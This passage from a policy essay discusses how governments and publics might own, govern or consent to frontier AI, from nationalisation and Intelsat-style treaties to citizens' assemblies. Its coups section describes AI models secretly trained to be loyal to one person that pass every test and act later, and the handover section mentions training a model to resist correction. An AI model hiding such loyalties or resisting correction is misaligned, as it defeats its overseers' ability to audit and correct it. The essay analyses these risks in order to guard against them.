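Some critics think governments will do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that safety experts doubt Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. An agency could have every power Amodei proposes and still approve a catastrophic model because its tests missed the danger or its director didn't believe the danger was real.

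Better tests would help with the first problem. For the second, legislators can write rules that don't depend on an official deciding to act. If a company needs a certificate before it can use a model, an agency that does nothing delays the model, whereas it would let the model through if stopping it required an order. A fixed waiting period doesn't depend on an official's decision either, although someone still has to enforce it.

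Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto a strong law until he leaves office. During that time, the states and the European Union may impose most of the binding rules on American frontier developers. A federal law that overrode the states without matching their protections would leave the United States with weaker rules than it has now.

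## Should governments or international bodies own or run advanced AI projects?

A regulator can stop a company from training a model, but it usually can't make the company merge with a competitor or put safety research before sales, as an owner can. Some people therefore want the state to own the leading AI companies or run their most advanced projects, and others want several countries to do so jointly.

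### From supervision to ownership

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or direct control of AI companies or their advanced projects. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can hide the many degrees of state control. American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin belong to private shareholders, but the government has considerable control over them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explains that the government is their main customer, requires security clearances, limits what they can share with foreigners and places its own employees in their plants.

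The table shows what typically changes as the state takes more control. A golden share is a share that carries a veto over certain decisions.

| Step | Who appoints the managers | Who sees unreleased models | Who decides how to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | Shareholders, through the board | Company staff and government inspectors | The company, within limits the government sets |
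| Non-voting public shares | The other shareholders | Company staff and any inspectors | The company |
| Golden share | Shareholders, through the board | Company staff, and officials if the terms allow it | The company, unless the government uses its veto |
| Half of the voting shares | Government and private shareholders together | Company staff and directors, including the government's | The board, where the government can block decisions |
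| Full nationalisation | The government | Officials and staff with clearance | The government |

A large stake in a company doesn't always give a government much control, and a single share with a veto can matter more than a 10% stake. According to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. If those shares had no votes, the government would receive money but have no say over OpenAI's next model. The Trump administration holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which comes with a veto, and has used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

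Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to get both money from the largest AI companies and control over them. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes his plan for a one-time 50% tax on these companies, paid in voting shares. The government would also get board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens. At Anthropic, however, the founders could still outvote the government unless the law also reduced their special voting rights.

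The government can also direct a company without owning any of it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders before other customers'. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the act.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

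*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, summarises his argument that much more spending, more computing power and better algorithms will produce AI that can do all cognitive work. He argues that armies will need that AI to compete, so the national security agencies will take over the research and the main data centres to keep them from China.

Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes Aschenbrenner's plan as a voluntary consortium of AI companies and cloud providers, with the government in charge. He did not expect soldiers to seize the companies. He wanted the companies to protect their work as carefully as the makers of the B-21 bomber do, and he relied on American checks and balances to prevent abuse, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

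Security is the strongest part of the case for government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. It cites a congressional commission on China that formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Outsiders can't easily check the claim about spies, but anyone who stole a model could skip years of work and ignore every safeguard its developer had promised.

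Still, the government protects the designs of privately built bombers without owning the manufacturers, and it could require the same security from AI companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* also asks which difficult step the United States could stop China from repeating. Engineers have found it fairly cheap and easy to build the software that helps a model work through a task, so that software might not stay secret. If the obstacle is chips, export controls protect the American lead better than a government laboratory would.

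The need for government funding is a weaker reason for a state project than it was in 2024. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in one share sale in November 2026.

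Some company heads are sympathetic to the idea. Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### The case from the left

Aschenbrenner wanted a state project to keep AI from China, whereas the American left mostly wants to take AI away from billionaires. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October column for the left-wing site Zeteo, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. On this view, a company that believes its product might kill everyone should not decide alone whether to build it.

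Anthropic's draft law would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. This threshold determines when regulators can use that special power, and smaller harms remain subject to ordinary law. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, mistakenly reads it as permission to kill up to 50 people.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published three days later, he argues that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act against them. But *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, says the Act may not go that far. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. The president could still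 demand priority for government orders. If the companies needed a bailout, the president could also set very low prices or put them into receivership.

That plan depends on a crash. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) also proposes acting when investors lose faith. But investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and buying Anthropic at its listing price would cost about 5% of a year's American GDP. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that even Senator Bernie Sanders's tax, which companies would pay in shares, would violate the compensation rule.

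Socialists also disagree about whether public ownership would help. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because developers built it from humanity's collective work. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to cut labour costs, and that public ownership would not change this. A public owner could in principle refuse to sell AI for that purpose, but it would lose revenue by doing so.

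Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders see a similar conflict in public shareholdings. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies offer the government shares because they expect friendlier policies in return. They would rather tax the companies' energy use and have the state develop its own AI. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories in the 1920s, and later created the TVA as a public body to run hydroelectric power. A government could likewise own data centres and rent them to companies on conditions. It would then control an essential input without having to manage AI research.

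### Thierer's objections

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes full nationalisation, voting shares and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that competition discovers which ideas work, while officials would choose winners and protect them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it.

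Thierer also worries that a government with a stake in the main AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people about a war or an election. This concern is realistic because White House officials have already tested chatbots for political bias. A golden share would give them another way to pressure the companies.

Thierer's argument about innovation is less convincing for frontier AI, because someone who wants a slower intelligence explosion could see a state project's slowness as an advantage. He also makes too little distinction between types of public stake. A fund with non-voting shares can't veto a model, although the politicians who control the fund might still want its value to rise.

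### One Western project or several

Nationalising several companies would probably mean merging them, which raises the separate question of how many projects there should be. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) study this question in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is less clear. By combining the companies' chips, the project might gain a large enough lead to slow down without being overtaken. But China might respond by speeding up, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project.

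Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model shows how much China's response matters. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, everyone knows everyone's capability, and each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The model gives a 45% risk of disaster. Merging the American companies into one reduces the risk to 23%. But if the merger also makes the two remaining projects so hostile that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk is 42%, almost as high as before the merger.

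One project is also easier to guard. Suppose spies have a 20% chance each year of stealing a model from any one company. With four companies, the chance that at least one loses a model is 59%, if the attempts are independent. A single project with the same defences would face a 20% risk if spies tried no harder, but it would also attract the spies who had been targeting the other three companies. The government could instead help several companies reach a high standard of security, which would preserve some competition.

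The greatest danger of a single project is concentration of power. Mostly for this reason, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad, though it calls the overall balance very unclear. It recommends improving whichever arrangement happens instead of campaigning for a merger.

### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader with a loyal automated army would not need soldiers' consent, and could also replace reluctant officials with AI. The head of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass every test and act on that loyalty only after the army had installed it. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it for hacking, strategy and persuasion to gain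 power step by step.

This undermines Aschenbrenner's reliance on checks and balances. Those checks have survived for over 200 years partly because presidents and generals needed other people to carry out their orders. A government project could give one chain of command both the best AI and the army, with no outside company able to recognise or resist misuse.

Private companies can be dangerous too, since a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in an AI model as easily as an official could. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. Buying from several suppliers would be impossible if there were only one project. If the US government merged the companies, Congress and the courts would need their own technical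 staff with access to the project's models and records.

### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can organise a huge technical effort quickly. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. But the government was creating an industry that barely existed, whereas an AI project would have to absorb companies that already have millions of customers. Those companies' employees could resign, and the US is not fighting a world war that would persuade them to stay.

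The project is a worse precedent for oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. The scientists had little say either. Seventy of them signed a petition in July 1945 about using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached Truman.

Even that degree of secrecy did not stop espionage. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the Los Alamos laboratory to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American bomb in 1949. The Soviets still had to produce plutonium, which took years, whereas someone who stole a trained AI model could run it as soon as they had enough chips.

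After the war, Congress gave the programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1947 the commission owned the country's fissile material and most of the plants that made it, although companies and universities ran many of the sites under contract. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. So civilians can regain control of a secret military project, and a state monopoly can later loosen. But civilians might be unable to regain control if AI systems had already made a project's leaders independent of Congress.

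The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Critics thought promotion too often came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided the two jobs between new agencies. A government that ran an AI project would have the same conflict of interest when it tested its own models. It would need a separate regulator with the power to stop the project.

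### A shared laboratory or a treaty company

If an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. The project's voting rules would then affect people everywhere, which is a strong reason to give other countries a say from the beginning.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared project. Its member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the council, which appoints the director-general. A "CERN for AI" would work similarly, with governments owning the computers and employing the researchers. No single country could direct it, and it would not have to sell anything.

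CERN's founding convention, however, forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Such openness suits particle physics, but publishing a dangerous AI model would be reckless. Bostrom adds that espionage would be hard to prevent among staff from many countries, some of whom would have diplomatic protection. He also doubts that such a project could keep up with companies or stop anyone else from racing.

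Intelsat is a more commercial model. Countries founded it in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network, and the members owned it as shareholders. A member's share depended mainly on how much it used the system, and determined how much it paid in and received in returns. On the board that ran the business, members voted in proportion to their shares. In another body, each country had one vote, and important decisions needed more than a simple majority.

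The United States began with about 61% of the shares in Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. Forethought has studied whether similar rules could make an American-led AI coalition viable. The United States would probably refuse to join an AI project in which it had one vote among dozens, but it might accept one in which it could buy the largest share. Its allies would get income and some influence, which they wouldn't get from a purely American project.

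Intelsat also started quickly, launching its first satellite eight months after the founding agreement, but the fairer voting rules took almost nine years. That delay did little harm in satellite communications. If the most important decisions about AI came in the first two years, however, the United States would make them while it still had a majority. Other members should therefore insist on their vetoes before they contribute money or chips.

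A treaty company would not end competition either. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own satellite network, Intersputnik, and China could likewise build its own AI project unless it joined the company or both sides signed a treaty limiting AI development. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of Forethought's work on these designs as work in progress that the researchers do not plan to continue.

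### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom thinks a new international body would take too long to set up if AGI is near. He proposes "open global investment", in which one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under their home government's rules, and people and governments anywhere can buy shares. He wrote in June 2025 that the existing industry was fairly close to this model. Anthropic's listing has since brought it closer.

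Bostrom's main reason is that countries already have laws, courts and stock exchanges that protect shareholders, and these may be more reliable than an institution that diplomats set up in a hurry. Wide ownership would also give influential people around the world a reason to defend the arrangement. For example, a Chinese investor who would profit from an American company's success might have slightly less reason to want a race or sabotage. Bostrom accepts that this would not persuade China to abandon its own projects today.

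Under Bostrom's proposal, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. It would keep its power to block dangerous models, so a project would need the consent of both the company and the state. Because regulation may be too slow during an intelligence explosion, he suggests holding regular meetings with a government task force, placing officials inside the company or even forming a public-private partnership.

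To make that promise credible, the company could put data centres abroad and give foreign governments partial control over its hardware. Suppose nine countries each held a digital key, and the data centres ran only while at least four sent regular approval. At least six countries would then have to withhold approval to shut them down.

Some of these protections could make AI less safe. Keeping copies of a model in several countries gives thieves more targets. Influential shareholders who would defend a company against state seizure to protect their money would also lose money from a long pause, so they might oppose strict safety rules too.

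The most obvious objection is that the model gives influence to people with money. Bostrom replies that a national project owned equally by all Americans, and by no one else, would distribute ownership even less equally across the world, because Americans are only 4.2% of its population. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for the national project. He adds that pension funds, charities and governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

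This is a fair answer to anyone who calls an American state project globally representative. But Americans with no savings, who can vote in elections, would have no vote at a shareholders' meeting. The calculation also treats influence as proportional to wealth, while Bostrom's example includes shares with 1 vote and shares with 1,000. If 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would control 91% of the votes.

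Open investment would also greatly enrich founders and early backers, some of whom may have made the world more dangerous by starting the race. Higher taxes on very large gains could recover some of this money, and would be compatible with the model as long as they stayed well short of confiscation.

### The models compared

The table applies the same five tests to each model.

| Test | US government project | Shared laboratory (CERN) | Treaty company (Intelsat) | Open global investment |
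|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Can pause without fear of American rivals, but may judge its own tests | No need for profit; outside rivals continue | Members can set common standards but expect a return | Several companies would still race without strong regulation |
| Security | Strong defences around a single target | Hard to protect with staff from many countries | Depends mainly on the host country | Depends on company and host; foreign data centres add targets |
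| Abuse of power | Greatest danger, with one chain of command | Lower, since no country has a majority | Lower if smaller members have vetoes | Company and state check each other, but founders may dominate |
| Speed of set-up | Perhaps months in an emergency | Probably years | Quick under one dominant country, slow on fair terms | Mostly exists already |
| Other countries | Excluded | One vote for each member | Votes mainly follow investment and use | Anyone who can afford shares |

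If transformative AI is a decade away, governments have time to negotiate something like Intelsat, with vetoes for smaller members and tight security at a few sites. If it could arrive in a year or two, the United States can realistically choose only between supervising companies closely and running a national project. Close supervision seems better at present, because it can provide much of the security of a national project without giving the same people control of both the best AI and the army.

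The case for a national project would be stronger if the companies could not protect a model that would give a thief a decisive military advantage, or if they kept racing in violation of the law. Congress could prepare by writing the conditions for a government takeover in advance and limiting it to the project in danger. The takeover could end automatically after 90 days unless Congress renewed it, and outside auditors could be given access to every instruction officials gave the AI.

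## What say should the public have?

Governments could supervise AI companies closely, or take over their projects, without asking the public. Whether that would be acceptable is a question of legitimacy, which is the right, rather than the power, to make decisions that bind others.

### Consent to an irreversible risk

A surgeon who is sure that a dangerous operation is best still has to ask the patient, who bears the risk and may weigh it differently. The same reasoning applies to people whom superintelligence might kill or put permanently under someone else's control. But a developer can't ask eight billion people one by one and stop if a single person refuses. As a substitute for individual consent, democracies give everyone a say through a fair procedure and let the losers try to change the decision later.

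This substitute works badly for irreversible decisions, because the losers never get their second chance. That is a good reason to want much broader agreement before building superintelligence than before changing a tax.

Waiting imposes a risk too, on people with diseases that advanced AI might cure, and nobody has asked them to consent to a delay. The argument from consent therefore can't settle whether to build or wait, but it supports giving people at risk from either choice a say in a decision that a few executives now make for them. Losing control of AI would be irreversible, whereas a society that waits can still build it later, though too late for people who die in the meantime.

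The experts in the 2025 Delphi survey gave affected members of the public little responsibility for reducing AI risks. The public could still have a strong right to be heard, just as patients have a say in whether they are operated on without being responsible for performing the operation.

### Which public?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A group can't vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. The principle offers a way to decide, but as the political philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose. He concludes that the electorate must include everyone any available choice might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Where that is impractical,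 he considers second-best measures, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or compensating them for harm.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known counterexample to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. A woman's choice of which of four suitors to marry greatly affects all of them, but none of them has a right to vote on it. The suitors have no claim over whom she marries, whereas people do have a claim to their own lives and to a part in governing themselves. The principle is therefore most convincing for risks of death or permanent loss of self-government. A start-up that loses money because of a safety rule should be heard, but it should not be able to block the rule.

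A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting law. This works for national elections, but it would exclude a Kenyan whom an American model might kill. If a thousand people drawn at random from the world's population had to decide about superintelligence, only about 42 would be American.

In practice, most of the world has very little influence over AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well 135 countries protect people from AI's harms, and their average score was about 35 out of 100. When countries in the Global South had a policy on a topic the index covered, it was legally binding in 22% of cases, compared with 58% in the North. In a foreword, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar attributes this to weak bargaining power, because these countries have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't replace. He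 praises Peru's AI law as one of the most comprehensive in the Global South, but Peruvian voters can still do almost nothing about whether a company in California trains its next model.

### The condition in the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. Under this condition, the public could refuse a system even if every expert considered it safe. This is reasonable, because people might not want to live alongside something far more intelligent than themselves, however well it behaved.

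But the signatories did not say who counts as the public, how large a majority is needed or how to measure it. The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The exact figures may be less reliable because the institute commissioned the poll, but better wording would hardly reverse such a large gap. Even if a later poll of Americans found the opposite, it would not amount to consent from anyone outside the United States.

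### What Americans told RAND

In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults about oversight of AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They used RAND's American Life Panel and weighted the answers to match the national population. Respondents rated three matters on a scale up to 10.

| Question | Answered 10 | Answered 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it that a responsible body monitors and oversees the most capable AI? | 48% | 78% |
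| How important is it that the United States leads the world in AI? | 37% | 72% |
| How concerned would you be if China led? | 38% | 72% |

The survey also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose another option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government received moderate support.

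Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that a person had considered every option and trusted none. That would be a much bigger problem for legitimacy, because someone who distrusts every option might resist even a competent institution, which someone without an opinion might accept. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups.

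People who considered oversight more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. The odds of choosing one over "none of the above" were about 23% higher for each additional point on the scale, after controlling for age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership. People more concerned about China were instead somewhat more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

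The odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were almost three times as high for people in households earning at least $100,000 as for those in households earning under $25,000. Poorer Americans, who could least afford to lose their jobs, were less willing to endorse the kind of arrangement that many policy experts favour.

The question was also about managing and operating AI, not regulating it. A respondent who wanted Google to run its own models and the government to inspect them had no way to say so. Sargent and colleagues nevertheless present the answers as preferences about oversight. Their results bear more directly on who should own or run advanced AI projects, where they count against both a purely American government project and leaving everything to private companies. But "multinational partnership" could mean anything from a shared laboratory to a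 consortium of companies, so the results are not a mandate for any particular design.

### Opinion in other countries

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes fear of AI as largely American. It cites a 2025 Stanford report that found more trust in AI in developing countries. In that report, 83% of people in China thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States.

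In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries building most of the frontier models.

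These polls asked about AI in general, and someone who likes a translation app may still oppose superintelligence. If people did feel the same way about superintelligence, the public might support it much sooner in China than in the United States. But Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, so a favourable poll there would be weaker evidence of consent than an election in which people could freely oppose the policy.

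People can also be concerned about AI without making it a priority. In the 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues in the United States and four European countries, AI ranked low among people's worries. It seems to have risen since, at least in the United States, where Wiblin considers it one cause of the Democrats' gains in 2026. But politicians could still win by promising lower prices and saying nothing about AI.

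### How public judgement can change decisions

Elections are the only method on this list that can remove a government. The 2026 midterms changed who will control Congress, but no federal law on frontier AI had followed by early December. A vote also combines many issues. Someone who wants both slower AI development and lower taxes may have to choose between candidates who each offer only one.

A citizens' assembly is a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that studies one question and recommends a policy. From late 2016, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent several months considering the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and recommended removing them. The government put repeal to a referendum in May 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate convention "without filter", but the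 government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. The Irish assembly had more effect because its work led to a binding vote.

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. Texas electricity companies held several of these polls in the late 1990s. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the results helped persuade the companies and the state to invest in wind power. In 2023, Meta organised a similar exercise on AI chatbots with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants changed some of their views, but it is much less clear what Meta did differently as a result.

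Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2023 in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the list its own staff had written. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests.

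The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added a principle about respect for people with disabilities to the constitution of Claude 3, its next generation of models. But Anthropic chose the participants' task, removed some proposals and kept the right to ignore the result. Anthropic also asked participants only how a model should behave, not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

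Unions can force a company to negotiate. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and under the resulting contract studios can't require writers to use AI. The strike worked because studios still needed writers. A strike has less effect once AI can do the strikers' jobs, so workers may have the most influence before automation is complete.

Customers can act faster still. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. But GPT-4o was known for flattering users too much, so consumer pressure doesn't always make AI safer. People who never bought a product also can't punish its maker by leaving.

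The public may lose political influence too. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, extends the worry about automated armies to bureaucracies and taxes. If machines can do the work of officials and data centres can supply the tax revenue, rulers will have less need to bargain with the public. This is a reason to write the public's rights into law while politicians still depend on its cooperation.

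### The handover dispute

In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about handover, the idea of letting AI systems make society's major decisions. No government has put this choice to voters, so the dispute is a good test case for what a company's staff may decide on their own.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He would have preferred to avoid permanent rule by AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could now stop it. Teslo found such views common after only three weeks in San Francisco. Her essay can't show how common they are, but it is worrying that someone who helps to decide what happens is so resigned to it.

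Two weeks later, citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a similar view was widespread inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources said some employees associated with Amodei agreed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson said Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

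Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for better decisions. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

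His competitors take almost the same position in public. Altman wrote in early November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Two weeks later he called a handover a "terrible idea", EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI went furthest, stating on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

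The leaders say similar things, so any real difference has to be in what their companies do. Amodei accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He has a point, because they all sell AI that works with less and less supervision, but so does Anthropic. Zvi finds Amodei's public statements consistent, yet argues that none of the companies has a better plan than handover. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

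Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs and AI that does particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but enough automated tasks could add up to a handover of control. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which Ball gives his own views and not the company's, explains how. If an AI can run a business better than any human manager, owners who insist on approving its decisions will lose customers to owners who don't, so they will stop insisting. If this happens across the economy, people will lose control of it without anyone voting for that or even wanting it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman also wants companies to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control.

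A company's employees may argue for handing control to AI, as anyone may argue for a monarchy, and may study how it could work. They go too far if they make it hard for everyone else to refuse, for example by training a model to resist correction because they trust its judgement more than the public's. Automating a company's research so completely that people can no longer follow it could have the same effect, whatever the staff intended. Decisions like these need approval from a public authority beforehand, because a later vote might not be able to reverse them.

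The companies accept much of this in principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, should determine the key decisions about AI. He also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade people's empowerment for resilience, and promised to be open about changes to its principles. Disclosing such a trade-off is better than hiding it, but it doesn't give the public a say in it.

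The question is harder if the public wants to hand power to an AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*, summarises several ways this could happen from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. In one, an AI called "President Claude" wins an election. In another, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it thinks best. Voters could legitimately elect an AI if they could remove it at the next election. They would have no right to give it permanent control, because they would be giving away their grandchildren's freedom as well as their own. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include even the freedom to sell oneself into slavery.

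The public could refuse a gradual handover only if it knew about it. Zvi reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Legislators could then set a level of automation at which a company must stop and ask for permission.

### Ignorance, unstable opinions and manipulation

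Specialists should estimate the risks of transformative AI, and the public should have a say in how much risk to accept. Most people can't judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour works, and they shouldn't have to vote on it, but they can judge how much risk is worth taking for a longer or richer life. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable chance of extinction depended heavily on how much people valued extra wealth, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make any one of those preferences correct.

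Unstable opinions are a more serious problem. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines changed people's beliefs about AI, and many of RAND's respondents had no preferred institution. A single poll or a hurried referendum would therefore be a poor basis for a permanent decision. Deliberative polls help because participants hear several sides before answering, but the views people form after studying a question may differ from those of the voting public. Repeating a survey over several years would also show whether support lasts.

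Companies, governments and campaigners try to influence public opinion, and AI could give them better tools. Amodei has suggested using AI to help citizens find common ground. Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" would go further and give everyone an AI representative that votes as they would after thousands of hours of study. This might answer the objection that the public knows too little, but whoever trained the representatives could quietly influence every vote. People would need a choice of independent suppliers and a way to check how their representative had voted.

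### Slow decisions and people without a vote

Ireland's referendum on abortion came about 18 months after the Irish assembly first discussed the subject. Under the 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes, a company could build about six new generations of AI in that time, so the public can't approve each model through a process like Ireland's. The public could help set the conditions in advance, such as the level of risk that should stop a training run, and leave regulators to apply them. A standing panel of randomly chosen citizens, already familiar with the subject, could also review an unusually important decision during the waiting period.

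National majorities may still ignore foreigners' interests. American voters could choose to race to build transformative AI because they would get most of the benefits, even if people everywhere shared the danger. Foreign governments can bargain for a treaty, but the weakest would have the least influence on its terms. A global citizens' assembly could represent people from every country in proportion to population, though at present no government would have to follow its advice.

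Future people can't vote or protest. Wales has had a commissioner to speak for future generations since 2016, but the commissioner can only advise and investigate, not block a decision. A stronger protection would require a large majority, in two votes several years apart, before a government could permit anything that would permanently remove people's power to govern themselves. This would protect unborn people's freedom to choose but make them wait longer for any benefits.

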